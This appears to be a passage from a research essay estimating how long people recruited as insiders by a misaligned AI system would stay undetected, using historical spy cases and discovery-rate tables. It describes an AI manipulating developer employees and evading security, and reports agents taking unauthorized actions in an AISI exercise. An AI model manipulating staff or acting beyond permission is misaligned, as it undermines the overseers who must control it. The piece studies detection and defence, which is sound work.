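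Watching the handler would be less useful if the handler were an AI. The KGB followed Westerners around Moscow and the FBI listened to embassy telephones, but an AI system doesn't need an embassy or a meeting place. However, its contact with a recruit would be mostly electronic, which can leave traces. AISI's security staff noticed their misbehaving agents within about three days because of unusual network traffic.

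Undercover operations might become easier. Mulligan expects convincing fakes to make people trust electronic messages less. A recruit who has only exchanged text with a handler would find it hard to tell an AI system from an FBI agent. The FBI has already used false handlers successfully against moles such as Victor Manuel Rocha, once it had a suspect.

Much would stay the same inside the institution if an AI did the recruiting. The recruit would still have to open files, copy or memorize them, or misuse some authority. Access lists and audit trails record those actions no matter who asked for them. Colleagues and spouses could still notice odd behaviour, and bank records could still show any unexplained payments.

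Contact with the recruiter might be a weaker warning sign when the recruiter is an AI. Rocha and Kendall Myers had to lie to security investigators about their Cuban contacts, but many employees now talk to AI systems every day as part of their work. Institutions may also overlook the danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared British guidance on insider threats with a sample safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use. The sample did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence employees.

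Some recruits might not think they were doing anything wrong. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) discusses how an AI system might sway its developer's employees, and suggests that some could become the system's advocates in good faith. They would have little reason to hide what they were doing, so colleagues would see it but might not recognize it as a security problem.

One AI system could also manage many recruits, so finding one might expose the rest. The AISI incident shows how this could work. Staff had records of all 122 runs of the exercise, so after a single alert they were able to go back through every run, and they found 19 unauthorized actions across ten of them.

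### A range of estimates

The historical groups suggest three discovery rates. In the table, each rate is constant, the recruit can be discovered at any point, and time runs from the first betrayal.

| Discovery rate | Historical basis | Undetected after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 0.5 a year | Americans on Herbig's list, in their first year | 61% | 8% | 1% |
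| Middle, 0.1 a year | Americans on the same list who had already lasted five years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Slow, 0.02 a year | Western sources in Soviet services, counting only those whom Soviet surveillance caught | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The fast detection rate, which reflects the many amateurs on Herbig's list, would fit insiders recruited by an AI system that approached people carelessly. The middle rate is probably too high for careful recruits, because it leaves out spies who were never caught and is higher than the likely rate for East Germany's agents in West Germany.

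The slow rate excludes discoveries that came from betrayals on the sponsor's side, so it best fits an AI system that acts alone and whose records nobody reads. But it is based on only two discoveries in about 114 years of spying, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.06 per year.

The next table shows how many of ten recruits would remain undetected on average. All ten start at the same time and face the same detection rate. "Separate" means finding one recruit doesn't help expose the others, and "linked" means it exposes all of them at once.

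| Discovery rate | Separate, 1 year | Separate, 5 years | Separate, 10 years | Linked, 1 year | Linked, 5 years | Linked, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 9.0 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Slow | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Linked recruits are either all detected or all undetected, which the averages don't show. At the middle rate, there is a 37 percent chance that all ten are still undetected after a year and a 63 percent chance that all ten have been detected.

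If insiders were recruited separately, the institution would almost certainly have caught at least one after five years at the middle rate, but about six would remain. Catching one recruit would therefore be a reason to look for others, even if that person knew of none.

Even if links between insiders gave each discovery only an even chance of exposing everyone else, the average number still undetected after five years at the middle rate would fall from about six to fewer than one. A host that kept its records and searched them promptly after an arrest could therefore greatly reduce the number of insiders who go undetected.

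An AI system might not keep working with the same person for ten years, because developers often replace their models within a year or two. A recruit who lost contact might stop spying but stay hidden, as Robert Lipka did for decades, so these figures describe the time until detection rather than the time spent spying.

### Whether human moles are the right comparison

Intelligence services chose many of the long-lasting moles for their access and temperament, and handled them patiently. An AI system might choose badly and lose most of its recruits within months. It might also give better advice than any human handler, at any hour. Institutions, meanwhile, will have their own AI to search logs and compare records. Any of these differences could move the discovery rate outside the historical range.

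Other comparisons suggest faster discovery. Known workplace frauds typically last about a year, as do the computer intrusions in one long-running spying campaign. If the discovery rate is constant over time, that would put it somewhat above the fast rate in the table. But fraud and intrusion are easier to spot than a mole who does only assigned work.

The comparison with human moles is more convincing for a person recruited by AI than for an AI that is itself the insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI models with human insiders, some of whom hid their actions for decades. An article in Lawfare also describes counterintelligence as a useful guide to AI, but notes that models don't betray anyone for money or ideology. A person recruited by AI could have those motives, along with a salary, a family and colleagues. Some recruits might even believe that their handler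 was human.

Historical cases are a reasonable guide to discoveries that begin inside the institution, such as a colleague's report or a check of who opened a file. They are a much weaker guide to discoveries that begin with the sponsor, which would depend on what AI companies record, how soon they read it and whom they tell.
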